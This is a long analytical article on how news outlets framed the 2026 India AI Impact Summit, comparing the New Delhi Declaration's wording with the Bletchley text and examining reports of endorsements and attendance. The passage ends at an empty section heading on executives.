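# How the news media covered the 2026 India AI Impact Summit: development, the Global South and frontier AI safety

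## The summit, its predecessors and what a news frame is

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) held in New Delhi in February 2026. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attended, and a public exhibition ran alongside it. It was the fourth in a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the first in the Global South. "Global South" is a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania; some writers say "Global Majority".

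The British government called the first summit to discuss severe dangers from the most capable AI systems. The Indian government presented the fourth mainly in terms of access, skills, growth and public benefit. Reporters in New Delhi could follow the host's emphasis, return to the dangers discussed at the first summit, or write about something else, such as investment or national prestige. It is hard to judge whether their reports still covered those dangers, partly because each summit's host used words like "safety" and "trust" a little differently.

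### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in England. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), was to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries could reduce them together. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 was no longer one in 2026. The hosts singled out misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions that people wanted it to follow. They planned for about 100 participants. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation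 to other international bodies and national governments, but said they did not mean to play those problems down.

Twenty-eight countries, including India, and the European Union signed the outcome text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the field, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it also welcomes "development-orientated" policies to help poorer countries build up AI capacity. The contrast with New Delhi is real, but it is easy to exaggerate in retrospect. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a set of essays by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues from the think tank Carnegie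 India, describes Bletchley as a conversation about "existential risks", a stronger term than the governments used.

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders were to meet by video on the first day and digital ministers in person on the second. The agenda in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) still included safety and the abilities of the most advanced models, but officials added innovation and the equal sharing of AI's benefits. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries, not including India, and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals".

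France and India then co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), participants aimed to work together on the science, practical measures and common standards that would make AI more sustainable and direct it to the public good. Trust in AI was one of five themes, alongside public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. In the closing statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants listed wider access to AI first among their priorities and credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with progress on safety. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the statement. The shift towards access had therefore begun a year before the New Delhi summit, and India had helped to guide it.

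The Indian government set its own purpose for the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit of 16 to 20 February 2026. It wanted to turn global discussions into "development outcomes aligned with national priorities", according to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a background paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Singh and colleagues approve of the shift because, they say, earlier summits had not asked how AI can reach people whom existing technology serves badly. Other commentators thought something had been lost in the change. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

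### How India described its summit beforehand

The fact officials repeated most was that this would be the first global AI summit in the Global South. It heads the list of key points in two official background papers, from January and February 2026, and Fortune included it in a photo caption afterwards. The fact is correct, but emphasising it is also a choice about what to notice. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay supporting the summit on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, objects that the term "Global South" often treats very different countries as one category. It traces the term's popularity to the late 1960s, when people used it for post-colonial economies. The essay also expresses the hope that New Delhi would correct an imbalance, because talk of existential risk had overshadowed AI's energy use, lost jobs, misinformation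 and digital exclusion.

The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras" and seven "chakras". The Press Information Bureau defined *sutra*, a Sanskrit word, as guiding principles, or threads that weave together wisdom and action. The three were People (AI that respects rights and widens access to services), Planet (energy-efficient and sustainable AI) and Progress (growth and productivity that reach everyone). The chakras, literally "wheels", were working groups, and officials said more than 100 countries had engaged with them. The names below come from the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), dated 8 February.

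| Official name of the chakra | What the organisers said it was for |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to training, and help for workers as jobs change |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that represents and serves diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | Faster research and wider scientific cooperation |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
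| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to the basic resources for building AI |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Productivity and inclusive development |

Even official documents used these labels inconsistently. Later in the same paper, the seventh chakra becomes "AI for Economic Growth and Social Good". A release from the Press Information Bureau (2025) two months earlier introduced seven chakras but named only six, omitting Science. PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026), a notice from the prime minister's website, calls People, Planet and Progress themselves "chakras". News reports that confuse the terms may have copied the mistake from an official release.

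Safety was one of the scheme's seven headings. Under it, the February paper lists 13 projects on topics such as bias and transparency, along with a national AI safety institute that India was then setting up. Neither background paper covers Bletchley's subject, the safety of frontier AI models. The word "frontier" appears once in each, describing "science" in one and "research" in the other. A reporter who read only these papers would have seen safety presented as a condition for public trust and wide use, with no hint that an earlier host had worried about biological attacks or loss of control.

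### The week in New Delhi

Most of the programme took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention complex.

- **16 February.** Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened the exhibition, as state radio reported in News On AIR's *PM Modi inaugurates India AI Impact Expo* (2026). Panels and keynote talks began the same day.
- **18 February.** The programme set aside this day for a research symposium. Modi was due to welcome visiting leaders in the evening, according to PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026).
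- **19 February.** This was the leaders' day. Modi formally opened the summit and, in PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), called for AI to become a means of inclusion "especially across the Global South". The programme also included a leaders' plenary and a round table of chief executives. The government closed the exhibition to the public for the day and extended it to 21 February to compensate, NDTV (2026) reported.
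- **20 February.** Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, summed up the outcomes at a press conference, and the government announced that the summit had ended.
- **21 February.** The government published the summit's non-binding declaration, which state radio covered in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

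The order of the last two entries matters because journalists who filed on closing day had a minister's summary of the results but no published text yet to compare it with.

Dates also vary between sources. The copy of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade carries the dates 18–19 February, and *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the government digital agency NeGD, gives those two days for the whole summit. Officials were probably separating the main diplomatic meetings from the five-day programme around them.

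That programme was very different from Bletchley's small closed meeting. Organisers expected more than 300 exhibitors on a site of over 70,000 square metres, and ran competitions for women technologists and for teenagers. Frontier AI was one of many subjects available to reporters. On 20 February, ministers and AI safety experts held a session entitled "International AI Safety Coordination: What Policymakers Need to Know". The official notice, on a page of releases headed by Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), opens with the concern that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, then discusses how developing economies can shape the rules.

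### What a news frame is

Studies of such choices usually start from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). Writers do this through placement, repetition or familiar symbols. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists covering foreign news during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, judged them to be atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

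Emphasis can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. Seventy-two per cent chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The psychologists then described the same two programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first programme when it was described this way.

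Here is an invented case closer to New Delhi. An AI company uses the summit to launch its most capable model at a low price. One newspaper's headline is "Most powerful AI yet reaches India's villages at a tenth of the cost". Another's is "Most powerful AI yet goes on sale before outside checks for bioweapon misuse". Both could be true. The first belongs to a development frame, which presents AI mainly as a matter of access, skills, growth and public benefit, especially for poorer countries. The second belongs to a catastrophic-risk frame. Written out in full, the two stories would run like this:

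| | Development frame | Catastrophic-risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Villagers lack tools that richer people already use | The model might help someone make a biological weapon |
| Cause | High prices, and companies that design for wealthy markets | A company that sold the model before outsiders had tested it |
| Judgement | Leaving villagers out is unfair | Exposing the public to such harm is reckless |
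| Remedy | Cheap access, local languages, training | Outside tests before release, and delay if the model fails them |

No headline contains all of that, and Entman did not require any single text to perform all four functions. He gave omission as much weight as inclusion. Each headline omits the other's central fact, and a reader who sees only one has little reason to notice the omission.

A story's frame is different from its tone. Suppose a third newspaper found that the villages never received the cheap model. Its report would embarrass the company and perhaps the host, but it would still use the development frame, because the problem would still be access. Entman found the same pattern in American news before the 1991 Gulf War, when politicians and journalists argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly came up.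 Critics and admirers of a summit can likewise disagree about who gains from AI without anyone asking about loss of control. One alarming quotation near the end of an investment story doesn't change its frame either. Entman distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a report and challenging its dominant frame.

The word "risk" also needs care, because it covers more than frontier safety. Fake videos, lost jobs and data centres' electricity use are all risks of AI, and a news report about them may well be about safety in a broad sense. Frontier safety is the narrower work of preventing severe harm from frontier AI, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control.

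### What different kinds of evidence can show

Official texts record what governments endorsed and how the host wanted people to see the summit, but not what newspapers printed. Attendance records can show who came and from where, though a delegate's presence is weak evidence of influence and no evidence of press attention.

Identifying frames requires reading whole reports closely and noticing what they leave out. However, a dozen well-chosen articles may not be typical of the thousands that appeared. And, as Entman warned, finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader.

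Large counts of articles or words help show what coverage is typical and can reveal change over time. But Entman objected to coders who add up positive and negative statements as if all were equally prominent. Counting uses of "safety" has the same fault, because it gives a headline and a passing mention equal weight. Many outlets also publish news-agency text, known as wire copy, with little change, so fifty identical articles show how far a story spread but reflect the framing decisions of one newsroom.

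Arguments about whether the emphasis on development displaced safety are a different kind of evidence. They depend partly on value judgments, such as how to weigh a shortage of clinics now against a possible catastrophe later, which counting articles cannot settle. They also include factual claims about what people said and signed in New Delhi, which anyone can check against the texts.

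## What the declaration says and how it was reported

The declaration, which reporters did not have on closing day, is short. It has a preamble, seven passages that officials call pillars, one for each chakra, and a conclusion. It states in its opening line that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". In the copy that the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted with a list of endorsers, the rest is mostly about platforms, playbooks and sets of principles linked to the seven chakras. The signatories support these items to different degrees, indicated by the verb used for each.

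### Seven pillars and two verbs

The signatories use "take note of" and "recognize" six times each. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists, without approving or rejecting it. Recognizing that something is important is more positive, but it obliges nobody to act.

| Pillar | What signatories "recognize" | What they "take note of" |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Cheaper and wider access to AI resources is important | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
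| Economic Growth and Social Good | Nothing | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying and scaling up successful uses |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, technical fixes and suitable policies are important; also the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and benchmarks | Nothing |
| Science | Removing barriers to research infrastructure can help scientists use AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
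| Access for Social Empowerment | Working together on AI adoption is important | The development of a platform for exchanging lessons |
| Human Capital | Nothing | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | A set of voluntary principles "would guide us" | Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure |

Neutral verbs such as "take note" let a government endorse the declaration without supporting everything it mentions. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter in the first row. More than three times as many took note of it in the declaration. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) adds that the European Union endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's products because it thought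 they duplicated work at the United Nations.

Lokendra Sharma of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that getting 89 parties to agree was bound to leave the declaration's pillars broad and generic. Sharma still welcomed the references to open-source AI and to a "multistakeholder" approach, which gives companies, academics and civil society a part in decisions alongside governments. James Görgen, a public policy specialist, objected to that approach in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, arguing that it lets rich companies outweigh states. Görgen wanted technology transfer and limits on the market power of large firms, and found neither in the declaration.

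Several critics said the declaration left out the United Nations. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), written by Konstantinos Komaitis for DFRLab, a research lab that studies digital policy and disinformation, points out that the declaration omits the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance due in Geneva that July. The closest the declaration comes to mentioning them is a promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". Görgen reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, hesitated over the text for this reason and that Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises a similar argument by Marília Maciel, who saw the cautious phrasing as a retreat from even modest collective ambition.

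### Words that are missing

The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Anda Bologa pointed this out for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), and a full count confirmed it. The figures below cover the body and headings of each text, but not titles or lists of signatories.

| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| risk, risks, risk-based | 18 | 0 |
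| safety | 12 | 0 |
| safe | 3 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 0 |
| human rights | 3 | 0 |
| inclusive | 6 | 0 |
| human-centric | 2 | 0 |
| equitable | 0 | 0 |
| Global South | 0 | 0 |
| voluntary | 0 | 10 |

The Bletchley text is somewhat longer, but not nearly enough to explain these differences. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety across the series and found 15 at Bletchley (equal to the 12 uses of "safety" plus the three of "safe"), 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Much of the fall therefore happened before India took over.

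Bletchley's declaration was also non-binding, but its signatories used firmer verbs. They used "resolve" four times, for example when resolving to support a research network on frontier AI safety. They also said the companies building the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making those systems safe, including through testing. The corresponding passage in the New Delhi declaration commends "industry-led voluntary measures".

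The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, described "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" as "especially urgent". The 2026 declaration has a similar sentence, "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but it refers to "aspects" instead of "risks" and does not mention urgency. The later sentence may or may not have been based on the earlier one.

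The New Delhi declaration expresses the idea of inclusion without using the word. Its signatories hope AI will "uplift all sections of society" and want every country to be able to develop and use it. But the declaration has no passage on the dangers that governments listed at Bletchley, including misuse, loss of control, and biological or cyber attacks, unless readers take "security aspects" to include them. The most concrete problem it mentions is AI's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

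The Bletchley declaration uses "inclusive" six times and "developing countries" once, although that summit was about catastrophic risk. Neither term appears in the declaration from New Delhi, where the summit was about inclusion. Görgen also noticed this difference in the use of "developing countries".

### When the words went, and who wanted them gone

DGA Group noted that the word "inclusivity" does not appear in the final declaration, although inclusivity was a central theme of Modi's address. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, TIME's correspondent, Perrigo (2026), reported that government posters in Delhi declared that AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". DGA Group also reported that negotiators had renamed a working group's proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons".

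Two of the seven headings that governments had to endorse in the declaration differ from the chakra names that the Press Information Bureau was using on 8 February. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The working group on safety seems to have kept its old name, since Singh and colleagues were still using it in April.

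"Safe" and "secure" have overlapping but different meanings. Security usually means protecting a system, or a country, from attackers. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as operators losing control of an advanced system, which could happen even if no hacker can break into it.

All of these changes came before the summit. On 10 February the secretariat of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, sent national delegations a version marked "revised". This restricted paper, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has both new headings and the Trusted AI Commons, and contains none of the words with a zero in the New Delhi column above. The final text corrects a few spelling and grammar errors, fills in the blank list of endorsers, and removes a gap left for the number of countries, but is otherwise the same. So if an earlier draft contained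 "safety" or "inclusive", those words were removed by 10 February, not during the week in New Delhi.

Vaishnaw told reporters on 20 February, the closing day, that there was "huge consensus" and that officials were "just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The draft supports his account, because the wording had barely changed in ten days. But he declined to describe the contents, and Perrigo could quote only one sentence of the declaration that day, from an EU press release, although European officials had held nearly the whole text since 10 February.

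Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that people had discussed risks including loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that these had not reached the official outcome. The declaration's wording was already at least six days old when the summit began.

Who asked for the changes is less clear. DGA Group says some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure" but does not name the source of the pressure. The United States is the obvious candidate because it had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. At the time, Computer Weekly quoted Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, as finding the refusal unsurprising because the Trump administration treated words like "inclusive" and "equitable" as forbidden. Her explanation is a campaigner's inference, however, and it concerns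 the Paris statement rather than the Indian declaration.

The word "secure" would have suited Britain as well as America. Singh and colleagues note that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the American government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. They also write that India stayed committed to discussing AI safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". Outside pressure and a host with little wish to resist it could both be part of the explanation. American influence is the most likely part, but the evidence for it remains circumstantial.

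### From the text to the news

The declaration says that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. News On AIR, the state radio service, reported that these benefits "must be equitably shared", following the Indian government's release announcing the declaration. The paraphrase adds a standard of fairness and turns a statement of belief into an obligation.

Other government wording also appeared in news reports. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) attributes the phrase "a broad-based global consensus on leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" to India's electronics and IT ministry. News On AIR used the phrase without attribution. NDTV, a private Indian broadcaster, reworded it in *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* as "a broad global consensus"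 on AI for growth and social welfare, with benefits "equitably distributed". NDTV also wrote that India's "democratised and inclusive" vision had won sweeping endorsement, and reported Vaishnaw's remark that the world had aligned with Modi's vision of human-centric AI. A viewer could easily conclude that 88 governments and organisations had agreed to those words, which were the Indian government's description of what it had achieved. NDTV did report that the new frameworks were voluntary and non-binding.

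Foreign writers also credited the declaration with things it does not say, so this cannot be put down only to Indian outlets repeating their own government. In Fortune, Nolan described an agreement "built around principles of inclusive, human-centric AI development", whose ambitions included health care, ethical safeguards and transparency. The declaration does not mention health, ethics or transparency. Nolan then criticised the signatories, saying they called for equitable AI while ignoring how few countries and companies control computing power. The criticism is strong, but the signatories had avoided promising equitable AI. Komaitis was more critical still, but also credited the declaration with "inclusive AI" and with acknowledging AI's risks.

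AFP's report, as published by Free Malaysia Today, stayed closer to the text. It stressed early on that the statement contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and it quoted the passage on security at length. But AFP also wrote that the declaration "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to "devastating new pathogens". A reader could reasonably suppose from this that the declaration discussed pathogens, when in fact AFP had added context that the signatories left out.

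Dawn in Pakistan and Khaleej Times in the United Arab Emirates ran the same sentence as wire copy. A local editor can still change a wire story's emphasis considerably with a headline. Khaleej Times used *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, which takes three adjectives from one of the declaration's seven pillars and makes a broad text about access look like a call for secure AI.

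Other accounts also reintroduced the word "safety". "Safe" had been replaced with "secure" in the declaration, but many writers treated the two words as interchangeable and changed them back. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, listed "trust and safety" among the pillars. The American trade publication MeriTalk reported a global shift towards "voluntary safety measures". It also quoted "Seven Pillars of Action" and "the foundation of global AI cooperation" as the declaration's own words. Neither phrase is in the text, and both sound like an official summary of it.

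### How many endorsed it

Reports give at least four totals for the endorsers, and most of the differences arose because governments kept joining after the declaration was published. The two organisations in the count are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poorer countries.

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total | Where it appeared |
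|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Not given | Not given | More than 70 | Vaishnaw, in eNCA |
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | AFP for the countries, News On AIR for the total |
| Undated list | 87 | 2 | 89 | Embassy of India, Belgrade |
| 23 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | EnterpriseAM |
| 30 April | 92 | 2 | 94 | Singh and colleagues |

The number 89 is easy to misread because it was first the total of countries and organisations and later the number of countries alone. Sharma and Komaitis used it for the total. Global Government Forum wrote "89 countries and the EU", which fits the later count with IFAD left out. Other writers did not distinguish countries from organisations. NDTV's headline has "88 Nations", and Bologa's "some 91 countries" includes the EU. These differences don't affect what the declaration means, but a reader comparing reports might wrongly suspect that governments had joined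 and then withdrawn.

Reporters paid more attention to which countries signed. China, France and India had backed the Paris statement, as The Wire reported at the time, while the United States and Britain had not. In New Delhi all five endorsed the text, along with Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Sharma thought it a great sign that states at war with each other could be part of the same project. Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), a Chinese article from June, listed China and the United States first among the 91 parties in its headline. Nolan also paired the two, although only the United States had changed its position, since China had already signed at Bletchley and in Paris.

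Writers disagreed about what the American signature meant. Singh and colleagues took American and British support as evidence that India had successfully balanced rival approaches to AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, suggested that the Trump administration might be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that such wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

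The declaration's text best supports Kak's starting point, whatever one makes of her conclusion about industry. The draft of 10 February shows that the contested words had been removed before the signing began, and "voluntary" appears in all seven pillars. The United States could endorse the declaration without giving up anything it had defended in Paris. India assembled an unusually broad group of signatories, but the declaration required very little of them.

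Britain's signature is harder to explain, and it received less attention. The British government had refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi declaration is hardly clearer about global governance and has two general sentences on national security. Neither AFP nor Nolan asked why Britain had signed this time. Global Government Forum mentioned only that every member of the G7 group of large rich economies had signed.

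### The companies' separate commitments

AI companies, not governments, signed the summit's other main text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Vaishnaw announced these two voluntary undertakings on 19 February, two days before the declaration came out. Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* quotes him calling them "a shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI". According to Singh and colleagues, thirteen firms signed, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, from the Indian news agency IANS, names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

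In the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The ministry mentioned "risks", but it meant those "associated with technological change", which here seems to mean mainly disruption at work.

The second concerns testing in languages and cultural settings that AI developers have neglected. Participants are to work with governments on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating models in those languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. The paper describes it as a clear but non-binding requirement to carry out multilingual evaluations. The official wording that Global Government Forum quotes is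 looser, since it leaves participants "flexibility" in their tools and methods.

"Frontier" in the title describes the companies that signed, not the dangers the word was associated with at Bletchley. The nearest precedent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit. The New Delhi title replaces "Safety" with "Impact". Perrigo wrote in TIME that the new commitments "made no overt mention" of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Three days later, Nolan described the same two commitments under the subheading "A pair of safety commitments".

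Perrigo's description is more accurate than Nolan's label, though Nolan's has some support. DGA Group understood the second commitment as a way of extending safety testing to more languages, and a safeguard that works in English but fails in Hindi is a real weakness. But the official description is about how well AI systems work across languages and cultures, and a company could meet it by showing that its chatbot gives good farming advice in Tamil. Neither commitment, as the ministry and these reports describe them, obliges a company to test whether its models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control, or to hold back a model that fails such a test.

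## Who attended and how attendance was reported

The Indian government promoted the summit as the Global South's first, but most of the national leaders it announced were European. *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026) lists the foreign ministry's 20 names alphabetically by country, without regional totals. The table sorts them by region and office.

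| Region | Heads of state or government | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Croatia, Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Netherlands, Serbia, Slovakia, Spain, Switzerland | Hereditary prince of Liechtenstein | 11 |
| Asia | Bhutan, Kazakhstan, Sri Lanka | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi (United Arab Emirates) | 4 |
| South America | Brazil | Vice-presidents of Bolivia and Guyana | 3 |
| Africa | Mauritius | Vice-president of Seychelles | 2 |

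Europe supplied 11 of the 20 leaders. Its share was higher among heads of state or government, at ten of 15, partly because all three vice-presidents came from the Global South.

The ministry published the list before the summit, so it shows only who was due to come. *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* (2026), from the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, names 14 of the 20 leaders listed among the guests Modi received. The Tribune's *PM Modi, Presidents Lula, Macron share warm bonhomie* adds the presidents of Brazil and France. For the other four, from Liechtenstein, Serbia, Switzerland and the Emirates, the evidence is the ministry's own total. Asianet Newsable's *India AI Impact Summit a grand success, says MEA's Randhir Jaiswal* reports that Jaiswal, the ministry's spokesman, said on 20 February that 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations had attended and that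 100 countries had taken part.

Several reporters wrongly described the whole group as heads of state. Capital FM wrote of "over 20 Heads of State", and *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) used similar wording. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, had encouraged the mistake. He told reporters to expect around 20 heads of state, according to *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only* (Gaurav, 2026).

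The European majority was easy to miss in reports that simply repeated the list. The Tribune's *20 world leaders to gather for India-AI Impact Summit* (2026), which is wire copy from the agency ANI, gives all 20 names and offices without remarking on where the leaders came from. Jaiswal did remark on it, but as a strength. He called the summit "truly global in nature" and pointed to 30 official delegations from Europe. StratNews Global's *India To Host AI Summit With Global South Issues On Agenda* noticed a different gap beforehand, which was that leaders from India's own neighbourhood would be missing. The outlet blamed elections in Bangladesh, Myanmar and Nepal rather than India. (Sri Lanka's president and Bhutan's prime minister did come.)

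"Global South summit" still fairly describes the venue, the host and much of the agenda, but it describes the most senior guests poorly.

### Two accounts of Africa's presence

The clearest criticism came from Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy. Nalwoga described a "stark representation gap" and said African voices were largely absent from high-level sessions, although Rwanda had co-chaired the working group on human capital. Nalwoga reported that only two African heads of state attended, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. However, the two were the prime minister of Mauritius, who is a head of government, and the vice-president of Seychelles, so no African head of state attended.

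Nalwoga also wrote that only 11 African countries, out of 92 that attended, endorsed the declaration. This probably means that 11 of the 92 endorsers were African, since 92 matches Carnegie India's April count of countries that endorsed the declaration, not the number that attended. Eleven is about a fifth of Africa's 54 countries. Nalwoga took the low figure as a sign of poor consultation or of an agenda that didn't fit African priorities. Governments with nobody senior in New Delhi may also have had less opportunity to sign.

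African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in the global AI race* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion, citing the same two leaders as evidence of "high-level political representation". It also mentioned a Moroccan minister, a Ugandan delegation of 13, and start-ups from Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Zambia. The magazine's readers are investors and managers, and the article told them where to expect contracts and pilot projects. Phasha's *A Turning Point for Global South Innovation?* (2026), a South African opinion article, also reported "strong representation from the Global South" and an Africa AI Village that drew thousands of visitors.

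These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a continent can have a busy exhibition space and very few people in leaders' meetings. ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* describes the Global South as taking "centre stage", but the two African delegates it quotes are an engineer from Uganda's technology ministry and a department head at Ghana's data protection regulator. Their positions support Nalwoga's point about seniority. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), Research ICT Africa was more cautious than either side. It accepted that having more than 100 countries at the summit promised broader representation, but asked what this meant for AI governance led by the Global South.

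A reporter in New Delhi also described attendance favourably, telling Vaishnaw at the 20 February press conference that "we saw significant representation" and mentioning the Africa village, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The summary above the transcript credits the minister with highlighting African representation, although the wording comes from the reporter's question.

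### China and the United States

*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026), published by NBC News, reported that neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, sent its head of state. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. The article also noted that the summit fell during the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

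China sent a delegation, though some readers may have concluded that it stayed away entirely. *Scaling the summit* (2026), in Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering institute IIT Madras, says China sent none because of the holiday. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary on 19 February and presented President Xi Jinping's proposals for governing AI, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Officials from two Chinese ministries and the embassy also attended. One of I-AIIG's academics had served as the Chinese expert in a working group and commented on the summit's final documents.

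Before the summit, NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy* treated Chen's expected visit as diplomatic news. Afterwards, Shaastra joked that China's real presence had been a Chinese-made robot dog that an Indian university had passed off as its own. Because China sent a vice-minister, a fairly junior envoy for a country of its weight, it is reasonable to call its delegation "thin" but wrong to call it "absent".

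The summit's dates, an awkward choice for an event about inclusion, may have kept others away too. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the former White House science official Alondra Nelson observes that the dates also coincided with the start of Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting.

### Executives present and missing

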